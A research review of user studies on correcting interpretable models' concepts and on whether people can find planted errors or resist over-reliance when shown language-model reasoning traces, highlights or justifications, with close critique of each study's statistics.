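Furby and colleagues treated agreement with the model as a sign of trust. Players agreed with it significantly more often on moves for which they had changed a concept with the sliders (86.7%) than on other moves (77.1%, p = 0.041). But a move counted as agreement if it matched either the model's original suggestion or one that appeared after a change. When players had changed a concept, they agreed with the original suggestion 76.7% of the time, about the same rate as on other moves. The increase therefore came from suggestions that their own changes had produced. This agreement may not reflect trust, because a player who already wanted to stand could adjust the concepts until the model recommended standing.

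The specialists, by contrast, agreed with the model's first diagnosis less often on images where they intervened (65.6%) than on images where they did not (81.8%, p = 0.03). The model was right on 70% of the images, so Furby and colleagues suggest that intervening helped the specialists trust it about as much as it deserved. It is at least as likely that the specialists intervened when they already disagreed with the model.

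#### Accuracy

Interventions did not significantly improve accuracy in either study. Specialists who intervened were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not (p = 0.46). These groups had only five and seven people, so the comparison could have detected only a very large effect. Players who intervened did not differ significantly in accuracy from the groups without sliders (p = 0.27) or from players who had sliders but did not use them (p = 0.195).

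Seeing the concepts seemed to help players even when they could not change them. With the accurate model, players who saw the concepts chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only the suggestion. With the less accurate model, they did so 81.4% and 78.1% of the time. The difference across both models was significant (p = 0.042), but each group had only 13 people, and the researchers ran many tests without adjusting for their number.

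Furby and colleagues also repeated the 2020 test with the values that people had entered. These values were mostly more accurate than the model's own, yet the model's answers usually did not improve, except with the less accurate blackjack model, which had more mistakes to fix. Furby and colleagues conclude that people and models rely on different concepts, so users correct features that hardly affect the answer. Part of the result is probably also due to players dragging sliders to see what would happen, rather than to enter values they believed were true.

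### Emails and sparrows

The experiment by Bogani and colleagues is much larger than the dermatology study and has the comparison groups it lacked. After exclusions, it included 705 participants across two studies: 363 judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 sorted the two species of sparrow. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model had labelled correctly. Participants were not told whether their answers were right, and the five most accurate people in each group won a £5 bonus.

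| Display | Emails: correct decisions | Sparrows: correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three groups with AI did significantly better than the group without it (p = 0.043 for the label only, p < 0.001 with concepts and p = 0.002 with interventions). The three did not differ significantly from one another. For sparrows, the groups with concepts (p = 0.016) and with interventions (p = 0.005) did significantly better than the group without AI, but the group with only the label did not (p = 0.512).

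The sparrow results don't show that concepts improve decisions more than labels alone. Neither group with concepts did significantly better than the label-only group (p = 1 and p = 0.637, after adjustment for the number of comparisons). Even the best groups scored only about three percentage points above the 80% they would have scored by copying every label.

#### Catching the model's errors

The researchers also looked separately at the items that the model got wrong, to see whether a display can prevent over-reliance. For emails, people who saw concepts were right on 68% of these items, against 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). This is the best evidence in the experiment that inspecting concepts helps people reject a wrong answer. It is fragile, though, because people who could change the concepts saw the same boxes but did not do significantly better than the label-only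 group on these emails.

The sparrow study did not replicate this result. The display made a significant difference to accuracy only when the model was right. In those cases, accuracy was 74% without AI, 85% with the label, 90% with concepts and 89% with interventions. When the model was wrong, judging by the overall scores, people who saw fixed concepts were right only about half the time, compared with roughly 70% for people without AI. This difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058). The boxes may have made the label more convincing whether or not it was correct.

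### Who corrects the concepts?

Participants were more likely to change concepts that the model had got wrong than those it had got right. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. The 2020 program, by comparison, got the correct value for every concept it looked up.

More than a third of the participants who could change the model's concepts never did (31 of 87, or 36%, in the email study and 30 of 86, or 35%, in the sparrow study). The instructions had asked them to adjust any features they disagreed with, even when they agreed with the label. Without such a request, the share could well be higher in ordinary work. Participants who did make changes changed only about half of the wrong boxes for sparrows and about a third for emails.

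On the sparrow task, people were right on 88% of the birds for which they changed at least one concept and on 79% of the others (p < 0.001). The difference remained when the researchers left out people who never changed a concept, so it doesn't come only from comparing those people with the rest. But people chose when to change concepts, and they may have done so on the birds whose features they could see best, which they might have sorted correctly anyway. For emails, accuracy was practically the same when people changed concepts (82%) and when they didn't (83%).

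#### The case for self-selection

The claim that correcting concepts is better than seeing only the label depends on excluding participants who didn't use the option to correct them. Excluding them raises accuracy in the interactive sparrow group from 83% to 86%, which is significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). The difference from the group with fixed concepts is still not significant (p = 0.710), so this analysis doesn't show that being able to correct concepts improves accuracy more than only seeing them.

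Random assignment makes the groups similar in motivation and ability, but excluding the people who ignored the boxes undermines that similarity. The researchers are then comparing the more active two thirds of one group with the whole of another. The label-only group surely contained inattentive people too, but the researchers could not identify and remove them because that group had no boxes to click. Suppose that motivated people score 86% and unmotivated people 76% whatever the display. Removing the unmotivated third from one group would then raise its average by more than three points, even if clicking the boxes had no effect.

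Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, known as self-selection, but argue that it is unlikely to explain the whole result. The same exclusion did not produce a comparable improvement for emails, as it should have if active users were simply better participants.

The reply is partly convincing, but their supplementary results weaken it. These results compare the groups' odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The odds in the interactive email group were about 1.1 times those in the label-only group before the exclusion and about 1.4 times afterward. For sparrows, the ratio rose from about 1.4 to 1.9. Active users therefore stood out in both studies, somewhat more so for sparrows, although the email difference was not statistically significant before or after the exclusion. Motivation may also matter more when people have to study an unfamiliar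 bird than when they read an email.

Comparing all participants by assigned group is safer, and it shows no significant advantage over the label. A future experiment could test the effect of active use by requiring one group to check every concept before answering, rather than letting participants choose whether to do so.

The researchers in the sparrow study excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited (38%), mostly for failing attention checks, and 130 of those who failed the checks were in the group without AI. To fill the groups, they assigned the last 151 people to particular conditions instead of at random. The results were the same when they analysed only the first 400 recruits. The uneven exclusions probably left an unusually attentive group without AI, which would make the benefit of the displays look smaller.

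### When could corrections help?

Bogani and colleagues propose three conditions for inspecting or correcting concepts to improve decisions. Users should find the task hard, because people who are sure of their own answer have little reason to look at an explanation. The concepts should be clear enough for users to judge, and users have to interact actively with the model.

As expected, the concepts were harder to agree on in the email task, and the bird task felt harder to participants. When two of the researchers checked the concepts independently, they agreed on 90% of the judgements about sparrows and 74% of those about emails. Participants chose the highest confidence rating for 25% of the emails and 12% of the birds, although people without AI were about equally accurate on both tasks.

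These conditions are reasonable, but two studies are too few to confirm them. The sparrow task felt harder, had clearer concepts, and used pictures instead of text, and any of these differences could have mattered. The evidence for active use also has the self-selection problem.

Another explanation is that correcting the email model's concepts could improve its accuracy by almost nothing. Bogani and colleagues ran the last stage of each model on the concept values recorded in the dataset, which shows how accurate the model would be if users corrected every mistaken concept. The email model was right about 93% of the time with these values and 92.3% with its own. Its remaining errors came mostly from emails that could not be classified from the six concepts, so a user could correct every concept and still get the wrong label. The sparrow model improved from 81.4% to 100%. The 100% is inflated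 because this dataset also gives every bird of a species the same concept values, but correction could still help this model far more. A developer can run this check in minutes, before building an interface for corrections.

It also matters whether the user knows more about the concepts than the model does. Furby and colleagues cite a system that recommends documents based on a list of the user's interests. When users edited the list, recommendations improved by 20–47%. People know their own interests better than a model does, but few are experts on sparrows. Furby and colleagues also cite a study in which people could choose which parts of a photograph a model should focus on. These people were right 72.68% of the time, compared with 73.57% for those who saw fixed predictions.

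### A small loss of trust

Bogani and colleagues measured trust with eight statements that participants rated from 1 to 7. Average trust did not differ significantly between the three groups with AI in either study. After the researchers excluded the non-users, ratings differed on one statement, that the system can do the task better than a human novice. For emails, the median rating was 3.5 among people who had changed concepts and 4 in the label-only group (p = 0.007). For sparrows, the medians were 4 and 5, respectively (p = 0.005).

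People who work with the concepts probably see more of the model's mistakes. But this comparison has the same weakness as the accuracy comparison, because people who already doubted the model may have been more inclined to correct it. The lower ratings were not better informed either. The model was right on 80% of the items, slightly more than novices without AI, who were right on 76% and 73%.

Wrong concepts can also lead people to reject a correct label. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrows that the model labelled correctly, Bogani and colleagues counted the wrong concepts shown to users. Among people who could not change the concepts, each additional error appeared to reduce the odds of accepting the correct label by 28%. Among people who could change them, errors had almost no effect. The difference between the groups was just significant (p = 0.042), but the 28% reduction on its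 own was not. Possibly, users who correct a concept and see the label stay the same learn that the mistake didn't affect it. Preventing such needless rejections may be a more realistic benefit of corrections than catching wrong labels.

### Changing the rule instead of the case

Correcting a concept changes only one answer, and the model will make the same mistake on the next bird. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) let users change the model's general rules instead. Their system shows a neural network as a decision tree, such as one that predicts house prices from living area and age. Users can edit the tree, and the system converts their version back into a network. It can also suggest better thresholds or rearranging the branches.

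In a study with 43 people, those who could edit the rules understood the model better than those who could only read them, and the model matched their own knowledge more closely. They also needed fewer edits and less time when the system made suggestions. The researchers attribute part of the improvement in understanding to the generation effect, the tendency to remember material better after producing it oneself.

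A model that matches its user's beliefs is not necessarily more accurate. In a preliminary study with 14 university students, most preferred rules that followed their own logic over supplied rules that predicted better. One participant said that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". A mistaken rule does more harm than a single mistaken correction because it affects every later case. The system's suggestions are meant to limit this risk. In the main study, they brought the edited models close to the best achievable performance while keeping much of what the users had written.

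## Can people find the wrong step in a language model's answer?

People can often find a single wrong step in a short solution to a school-level problem, and their success depends on how the solution is written and displayed. There is much less evidence about the long reasoning traces that current models generate.

### Planting an error

Researchers usually study this by planting an error in a correct reasoning trace, so that they know exactly where it is. They then mix altered traces with untouched ones. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, used school problems such as this one: a bathroom has 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length, so what is its area in square feet? An experimenter could alter the fourth step of the solution:

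1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches.
2. 60 inches is 5 feet.
3. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
4. 120 inches is 12 feet.
5. The area is 5 × 12 = 60 square feet.

Participants say whether the solution contains an error and, if so, in which step. Reporting any error in the altered solution counts as detecting it, but only choosing step 4 counts as locating it. Someone who chooses step 5, which is a correct multiplication, has detected the error without locating it. Reporting an error in the unaltered solution is a false alarm.

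A participant could detect every error by calling every solution wrong. Locating the wrong step by guessing is harder, because someone who picks one of five steps at random will be right only 20% of the time.

### Why false alarms add up

Dividing an answer into more parts gives the reader more chances to doubt a correct one. If a reader wrongly flags each correct step with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

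1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05 and six steps, this is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%.

| Correct steps | Chance of a false alarm at 5% per step | Rate per step that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 26% | 0.85% |
| 28 | 76% | 0.18% |
| 154 | over 99.9% | 0.03% |

The last two rows use the smallest and largest numbers of checkable sentences in 13 long traces from *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026). People's mistakes are probably not independent, because someone who misreads the problem may doubt several steps in a row. False alarms would then cluster in fewer traces than the formula predicts.

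False alarms matter most when the model is usually right. Suppose that 10 of 100 six-step traces contain an error and a reader catches 9 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 26%, she also flags about 24 of the 90 correct traces, so only 9 of the 33 traces she flags contain an error. If she rejected every answer she flagged, she would make 25 mistakes, compared with 10 if she accepted them all without reading them.

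### Six ways of writing the reasoning

Lim and colleagues recruited 50 people through university classes. In the error-detection part of the study, each person saw one problem in all six formats, with errors planted in some of them. The problems were school arithmetic, logic puzzles, and questions that required combining facts from several passages. GPT-5 wrote the traces, which averaged just under four steps.

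| Format | Chose the wrong step correctly | False alarms | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 people |
| Plain chain of steps | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| Majority vote | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Plan and execution (Plan-and-Solve) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
| Sub-questions (Least-to-Most) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
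| Template | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |

Participants reacted to at least 92% of the altered traces in every format, so the formats differed mainly in how easily people could find the error. The percentages for locating the error cover only people who named a step. Counting everyone who saw an altered trace, people located the error in 21 of 24 plain chains (88%), 12 of 24 plans (50%) and 19 of 26 lists of sub-questions (73%).

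Plan-and-Solve was the most popular format, although participants often failed to find the error in it. When asked which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, thirteen chose sub-questions and ten chose the plain chain, although sub-questions had the highest false-alarm rate.

#### How firm are these differences?

Lim and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives about p = 0.004 for the difference in localization between the plain chain and the plan. That is fairly strong evidence for a single comparison, but it would narrowly miss the usual threshold after adjustment for all 15 pairs of formats. The differences in false alarms could easily be due to chance. The plain chain had two false alarms and the plan had five (p = 0.42), and the comparison with sub-questions gives p = 0.24. "I cannot determine"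 also counted as a false alarm, so some of the seven or so people who gave these answers may have been undecided rather than mistaken.

An even bigger limitation is that the researchers altered only six plain chains and six plans, so the gap in localization may partly reflect where the errors happened to fall in those few texts. They planted errors in the fact-combining questions only for the sub-question and template formats, so the localization figures for these two formats cover a different mix of problems. Participants also saw the same problem six times and could probably spot some errors by noticing that one version disagreed with the others, which a chatbot user with a single answer can't do.

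A plan may be harder to check because it gives the same steps twice, once as an intention and once as a calculation, so a reader has two places to look for the same mistake. None of the 12 people who found the wrong step in a plan correctly identified the type of error, compared with 10 of the 21 who found it in a plain chain. This suggests that people who read plans were less sure what was wrong, though a few oddly worded errors could also explain the difference.

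Lim and colleagues also asked participants which step was most important for the answer. On a scale where 0 is agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, agreement between participants ranged from 0.11 for the template to 0.37 for the majority vote. Dividing an answer into steps evidently didn't make it obvious which ones to check most carefully.

### Four ways of displaying the same steps

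Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning nearly constant and varied how they displayed it. Each of their 125 student participants judged ten solutions in one of four displays: plain text, text shown one step at a time, lines of pseudo-code, or a graph with arrows between quantities. The last three were interactive. They placed the problem beside the solution, summarized its numbers, gave each quantity its own colour and had buttons for moving between steps.

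| Display | Correct verdicts | Wrong step identified | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Stepwise text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive displays were significantly better than plain text for verdicts (p = 0.047, 0.023 and 0.003, in the order of the table) and for identifying the wrong step. They did not differ significantly from one another in verdicts, so the study doesn't show that a graph is better than coloured text with buttons. It also doesn't show that the interactive displays save time, because no pairwise difference in time was significant.

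The paper reports the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for participants' verdicts, their identification of wrong steps, and the time they took. Three different outcomes would almost never produce identical figures, so at least two of the three results are probably copying errors. The pairwise tests are therefore better evidence.

#### Nine wrong solutions out of ten

Each participant saw nine solutions with errors and one without. Someone who answered "incorrect" every time would have been right 90% of the time, above the average for every display. A display that only made people more suspicious would therefore have looked like an improvement. The results for finding the wrong step are more convincing, because suspicion alone doesn't help a participant choose among four to seven steps.

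The study provides almost no information about false alarms, because each person saw only one correct solution. That gave about 30 chances for a false alarm in each display. Zhou and colleagues explain that they wanted every participant to see all nine types of error, and that adding nine correct solutions would have tired them. But they could have kept the session at ten solutions by giving each person five with errors and five without, and rotating the error types between participants.

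The summary of the problem's numbers may also have helped participants more than it would in practice, because it gave them a reliable reference for checking the steps. A chatbot that misreads a question could repeat the mistake in its own summary.

### When highlights hide the mistake

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler aid. A language model repeats the question, marks facts in it as important, and marks where its answer uses them. The user sees matching colours in the question and the answer.

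The researchers recruited 63 students to judge ten answers each, with two minutes per answer and no scratch paper. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong, and the errors were the models' own rather than planted. Some students saw the highlights, while others saw the same text without them. The students judged only whether the final answer was correct and did not have to find a wrong step.

| Display | Time per answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
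|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 47.26 seconds | 84.48% | 54.83% |
| No highlights | 62.38 seconds | 78.82% | 72.21% |

People with highlights were about 24% faster, but they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for people without highlights. They were more willing to accept any answer and also worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Their acceptance rate was 39 percentage points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, versus 51 points higher for people without highlights.

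This effect may be exaggerated because the researchers recorded a rejection whenever someone ran out of time. The group without highlights was slower, so it probably ran out of time more often. These extra rejections would have raised its score on wrong answers and lowered its score on correct ones, even if the highlights had no effect on anyone's judgement.

Two examples of answers that people wrongly accepted suggest how highlights can mislead. In one, a passage about an American football game mentioned three field goals in the last quarter. The model highlighted only two and answered "two". A reader who checked the highlighted facts would have found them all true and could easily have missed the third field goal. In the other, the model used the right numbers but calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. Highlights can show where the numbers came from but not whether the multiplication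 is correct.

#### Does faster checking make up for missed errors?

Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right more than half of the time. They estimate users' overall accuracy as

P = M × H₁ + (1 − M) × H₂

where M is the share of the model's answers that are correct, H₁ is users' accuracy on correct answers, and H₂ is their accuracy on wrong ones. With the figures from the experiment, highlights increase overall accuracy once the model is right more than about 75% of the time. At 90%, users would be right 81.5% of the time with highlights and 78.2% without them.

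This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious. For 1,000 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, highlights would stop users from rejecting about 51 correct answers but lead them to accept about 17 more wrong ones. Highlights would therefore do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is over three times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, which is probably true for a drug dose. The estimate also assumes that people would behave the same way when errors are rare, although they might become less careful.

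### Why the results seem to conflict

More structure seemed to make errors harder to find in Lim and colleagues' study but easier in Zhou and colleagues' study. The two studies changed different things. Lim and colleagues had the model write a new text for each format, so their design can help a developer choose how to prompt a model, but it can't separate the effects of layout and text.

Zhou and colleagues started with one solution, labelled its facts, steps and results, and displayed it in four ways. This is better evidence that the display itself matters, but it can't show which feature helped, because colour, the summary and the buttons all appeared together. *Graphionale* (2026), which studies how graphs of a model's reasoning affect people's decisions, also tries to keep the content constant. In that study, a model writes the text version from a map of the argument's claims and the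 links between them.

Both results can be true, because a plain chain may be the easiest text to check and colours and buttons may make it easier still. Zhou and colleagues' stepwise display was essentially a plain chain with colours and buttons added. Neither study tested whether these tools would also help people check a plan or a list of sub-questions.

The two studies' percentages can't be compared directly because Lim and colleagues used shorter traces and two types of planted error instead of nine, and showed each person the same problem repeatedly. For plain text, people located 95.5% of the errors in one study and 66.1% in the other.

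Colour seems to have helped people find errors in Zhou and colleagues' displays but made errors harder to find in Nguyen and colleagues' displays. Zhou and colleagues' participants had no time limit, could go through the solution one step at a time, and had to name the wrong step if they called a solution wrong. Nguyen and colleagues' participants had two minutes to judge the whole answer. Having to name a step probably encourages people to check the reasoning as well as the numbers used in it. An experiment could test this by asking only half of its participants to name the step.

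### How far does school arithmetic generalize?

The problems in Zhou and colleagues' study are meant for children in grades 3 to 8, but every participant had taken a mathematics course beyond high school. The researchers defend this choice by comparing the participants to code reviewers, who check work instead of producing it. For the same reason, they expect their designs to help with spreadsheets and medical diagnoses too.

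This is reasonable for displays that make it easier to follow numbers from one step to the next. But a student who doubts that 120 inches is 12 feet can work out the answer in seconds, which a patient who doubts a step in a diagnosis usually can't do. School arithmetic is close to the easiest case, so people would probably find the wrong step less often in harder subjects than they did in these studies.

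#### Traces with a hundred steps

Longer traces are harder to check for other reasons. The 13 traces that Chen and colleagues examined contained 2,030 sentences, and 1,171 of these made a checkable claim, or about 90 per trace. The model later corrected some of its errors, so a wrong step isn't necessarily a reason to reject the answer.

In other cases there is no clear wrong step. In one trace, the task was to find how many times a particular baseball player batted in the 1977 season. The model first gave some statistics from memory and marked them as uncertain. Later steps repeated them as facts, without any new evidence. A reader could reasonably blame either the original guess or the first sentence that presented it as fact.

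Chen and colleagues built a tool, ReasonDiag, to help people check such traces. It splits a trace into sentences and identifies which sentences depend on others. It looks up factual claims on the web and uses a logic program to test whether conclusions follow from their premises. It shows suspicious sentences in red, with lines to the later steps they affect. In one session, a mathematics student used these lines to follow the wrong answer in a 97-step calculation back to a borrowing mistake in a subtraction.

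The tool caught about 80% of the errors that human annotators had found, but only about 31% of its flags were right. Asking GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong caught fewer errors (66%), but more of its flags were right (43%). Chen and colleagues deliberately favoured catching errors, arguing that a missed error forces the user to search the whole trace, while a false flag takes only a quick check. That makes sense if the user can settle each flag quickly. Roughly seven in ten red marks would mislead a user who can't, and the tool would add to the false-alarm problem.

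Sixteen people used the tool and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating wrong steps. The study did not measure how often they correctly identified the wrong step. High ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because Plan-and-Solve was popular with the people who struggled to find errors in it.

### Checking one claim at a time

Claims in a finished answer are in some ways easier to check than steps, because a reader can compare each claim with a document without following an argument. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a similar task, in which people rated whether single AI-written sentences were factually correct. Across ten experiments, the researchers varied the help an AI assistant gave the raters, including search results, selected evidence, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score.

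Search results and short pieces of evidence helped people without making them rely too much on the assistant, but verdicts and confidence scores did cause over-reliance. This is a problem for displays that colour each claim as "supported" or "contradicted", since the colour is a verdict. A safer design might put the relevant passage beside each claim and let the reader judge.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar pattern when people checked AI-generated answers against a document. Some had only the full document, while others also had either retrieved passages or an explanation written by a language model. Both aids made checking faster, but the explanations made people worse at detecting wrong answers. Passages worked well for simple checks, but the study suggests that people may be more accurate on complex ones if they are sent to the full document.

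Rating one sentence at a time leaves out much of the difficulty of checking a long answer. If a reader wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, an answer with 40 correct claims has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. *Human-AI Complementarity* combined human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence, and the combination was more accurate than either alone. This method could also reduce the number of claims a person must check. If the AI were confident about 30 of the 40 claims, the reader would have only 10 to check, and the chance of a false alarm would fall to 40%. However, the reader would not see any errors the AI had missed in the other 30.

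## Do visible steps lead people to accept wrong answers?

Visible steps sometimes lead people to accept more wrong answers. They did in a fact-checking study, but they had little effect on how often people accepted wrong answers in a study of hard science problems, and they helped people override a model's errors on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. The likeliest reason is that some steps let the reader check the answer and others don't, though few of these experiments set out to test this.

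### Persuasion and discrimination

A display is persuasive if it makes people accept more answers, right or wrong. It improves discrimination if it makes them better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 30 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 55 of 100 |
| Persuasive steps | 40 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 55 of 100 |
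| Informative steps | 40 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 75 of 100 |

The persuasive steps add ten acceptances to each column, so the user judges no better than with the answer alone. The gap between the two acceptance rates is a simple measure of discrimination. It is 10 percentage points for both the answer alone and the persuasive steps, and 50 points for the informative steps. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes the same distinction using signal detection theory, which separates people's general tendency to accept advice from their ability to tell good advice from bad.

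Persuasion is easy to mistake for an improvement when the model is usually right. If 90 of the 100 answers were right and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the user would judge 59 correctly with the answer alone, 75 with persuasive steps and 79 with informative ones. The persuasive steps would appear to help a great deal, even though the user would accept seven of the ten wrong answers instead of five.

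In 2021, Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than both people working alone and the best human-AI team. In that situation, anything that makes people copy the AI will improve their accuracy.

### Seeing the steps and doing the steps

In the fact-checking study by He and colleagues, 233 people judged ten claims, each combining three facts. Participants read Wikipedia documents and gave a first answer, then saw the AI's advice and gave a final one. The AI was right about seven of the ten claims.

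One group saw only the AI's final advice. Another also saw how the AI had divided the claim and what it had concluded about each fact. A third group saw the same information as the second, but only after judging the three facts themselves. A fourth did the same as the third while also rating how useful each document was. The acceptance rates below are averages of the results for individual claims.

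| Display | Accuracy | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final advice only | 71% | 86% | 66% |
| AI's steps shown | 67% | 86% | 76% |
| Steps done by the user | 66% | 80% | 66% |
| Steps done and evidence rated | 62% | 74% | 68% |

Showing the steps led people to accept more wrong advice but not more right advice. He and colleagues also measured how well people kept to a correct first answer when the AI contradicted it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.73 when people saw only the final advice and 0.47 when they saw the steps, a significant difference.

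The evidence for a general increase in reliance is weaker. People who saw the steps agreed with the AI 83% of the time, compared with 80% for those who saw only the advice. This difference is significant according to the paper's text, but it is not among the significant differences listed in the accompanying table. All the evidence about wrong advice comes from only three claims.

#### Does the stepwise workflow help when advice is misleading?

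On the three misleading claims, people who did the steps themselves rejected the AI's wrong advice 34% of the time, compared with 24% for those who only saw the AI's steps and 34% for those who saw just its final advice. He and colleagues conclude that doing the steps can help when the AI's advice is misleading, but this is true only in comparison with seeing the steps. Doing the steps seems to have prevented the harm from showing them, without giving any further protection.

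The averages were equal, but the results on individual claims went in opposite directions. For a false claim about a species of moth, 26% of the people who did the steps rejected the AI's wrong advice, compared with 9% of those who saw only the advice. For a true claim about the luxury travel company Belmond, the figures were 15% and 33%. Users had to find only one false fact to reject the moth claim, but they had to confirm all three facts to accept the Belmond claim. Checking facts one by one may therefore make it easier to catch a false claim that the AI has accepted and harder to defend a true claim that the AI has rejected, but three claims are too few to tell.

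#### People who judged the steps well

He et al. also split the people who did the steps in half by how accurately they had judged the individual facts. The more accurate half got 70% of the final answers right, compared with 58% for the less accurate half (p < 0.001). They take this as evidence that the workflow is effective when people consider the steps properly.

This is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign anyone to judge the facts well. Careful readers would probably do better at both tasks with any display. The more accurate half's 70% was also no higher than the accuracy of people who never saw a step. They did no better at keeping a correct first answer against wrong advice (0.56, compared with 0.55). Their advantage was in switching to the AI's answer when it was right and they had been wrong.

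Asking people to rate the documents was meant to make them examine the evidence more carefully, but it increased their mental effort and reduced their accuracy. Participants who reported more expertise with language models trusted the AI more and were slightly less accurate.

### Reasoning traces for problems that users can't solve

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had some relevant knowledge but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

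Five groups of 25 people each saw a different display. One display showed only the answer, one added R1's full reasoning trace, and one added a reasoning summary. The other two added text that another model wrote afterwards. In the one-sided version, that model was told to explain why the answer was correct. In the other, it gave arguments for and against it.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

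false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

| Display | Accuracy | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Reasoning summary | 56.2% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| One-sided justification | 58.3% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

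The traces reduced false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, only because people accepted more right answers. They accepted just as many wrong ones. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people with traces would accept 75 right ones and 54 wrong ones, so their false trust is 54/129, or 42%. People with the answer alone would accept about 60 right ones and 54 wrong ones, so their false trust is 47%.

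#### The figures and the conclusion

In the paper's results, traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points compared with the answer alone and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. The gap between the two rates grew from 6 points to 21, the same gap as with arguments for and against. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces, like one-sided justifications, are persuasive but not informative because they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct.

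The conclusion fits the one-sided justification slightly better, since that justification raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, but it also raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points. The best argument that traces persuade people somewhat is that people who saw them didn't accept fewer wrong answers, as they should have if they had only become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

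Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and justifications "significantly increased false trust" compared with the answer alone, although the answer-only group had the highest false trust. They attribute this to the group's limited knowledge of the subjects, but the other groups came from the same population.

The paper includes no significance tests for these comparisons. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements. A simple test that treats the judgements as independent gives p = 0.03 for the increase in right answers accepted with traces, and p = 0.3 for the drop in wrong answers accepted with arguments for and against. The real uncertainty is larger, because each person made several judgements and four of the eight problems each person saw were the same for everyone. The study therefore doesn't establish that any of the displays helped or harmed people.

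#### Explanations that people found helpful

Participants' ratings are a better sign of persuasion. After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they found helpful and 36% of the others. They judged 56% of the answers in the first group correctly and 67% in the second. However, they gave the rating after the judgement, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

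The ratings also provide little evidence of faithfulness. Participants found the one-sided justification helpful in 83% of cases and the actual trace helpful in only 57%, although a different model had written the justification afterwards.

Arguments for and against look promising, because people accepted the same share of answers as they did with the answer alone (57%), but more of the accepted answers were right. That difference could be due to chance, and it isn't obvious why the arguments would help. In the paper's example, the answer to a calculus problem is correct, and the arguments against it list mistakes someone could have made, such as forgetting to halve a result, without showing that any were made. A reader who can't do the calculation can't tell whether any were.

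### Agreeing with the verdict

People may judge the reasoning by whether they like its conclusion. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this with moral questions. They showed each of 800 online workers one case, with a picture, a short description of a situation, a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The reasoning had either no planted flaw or one: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail.

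Participants reported whether the reasoning contained an error, but did not have to locate it. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

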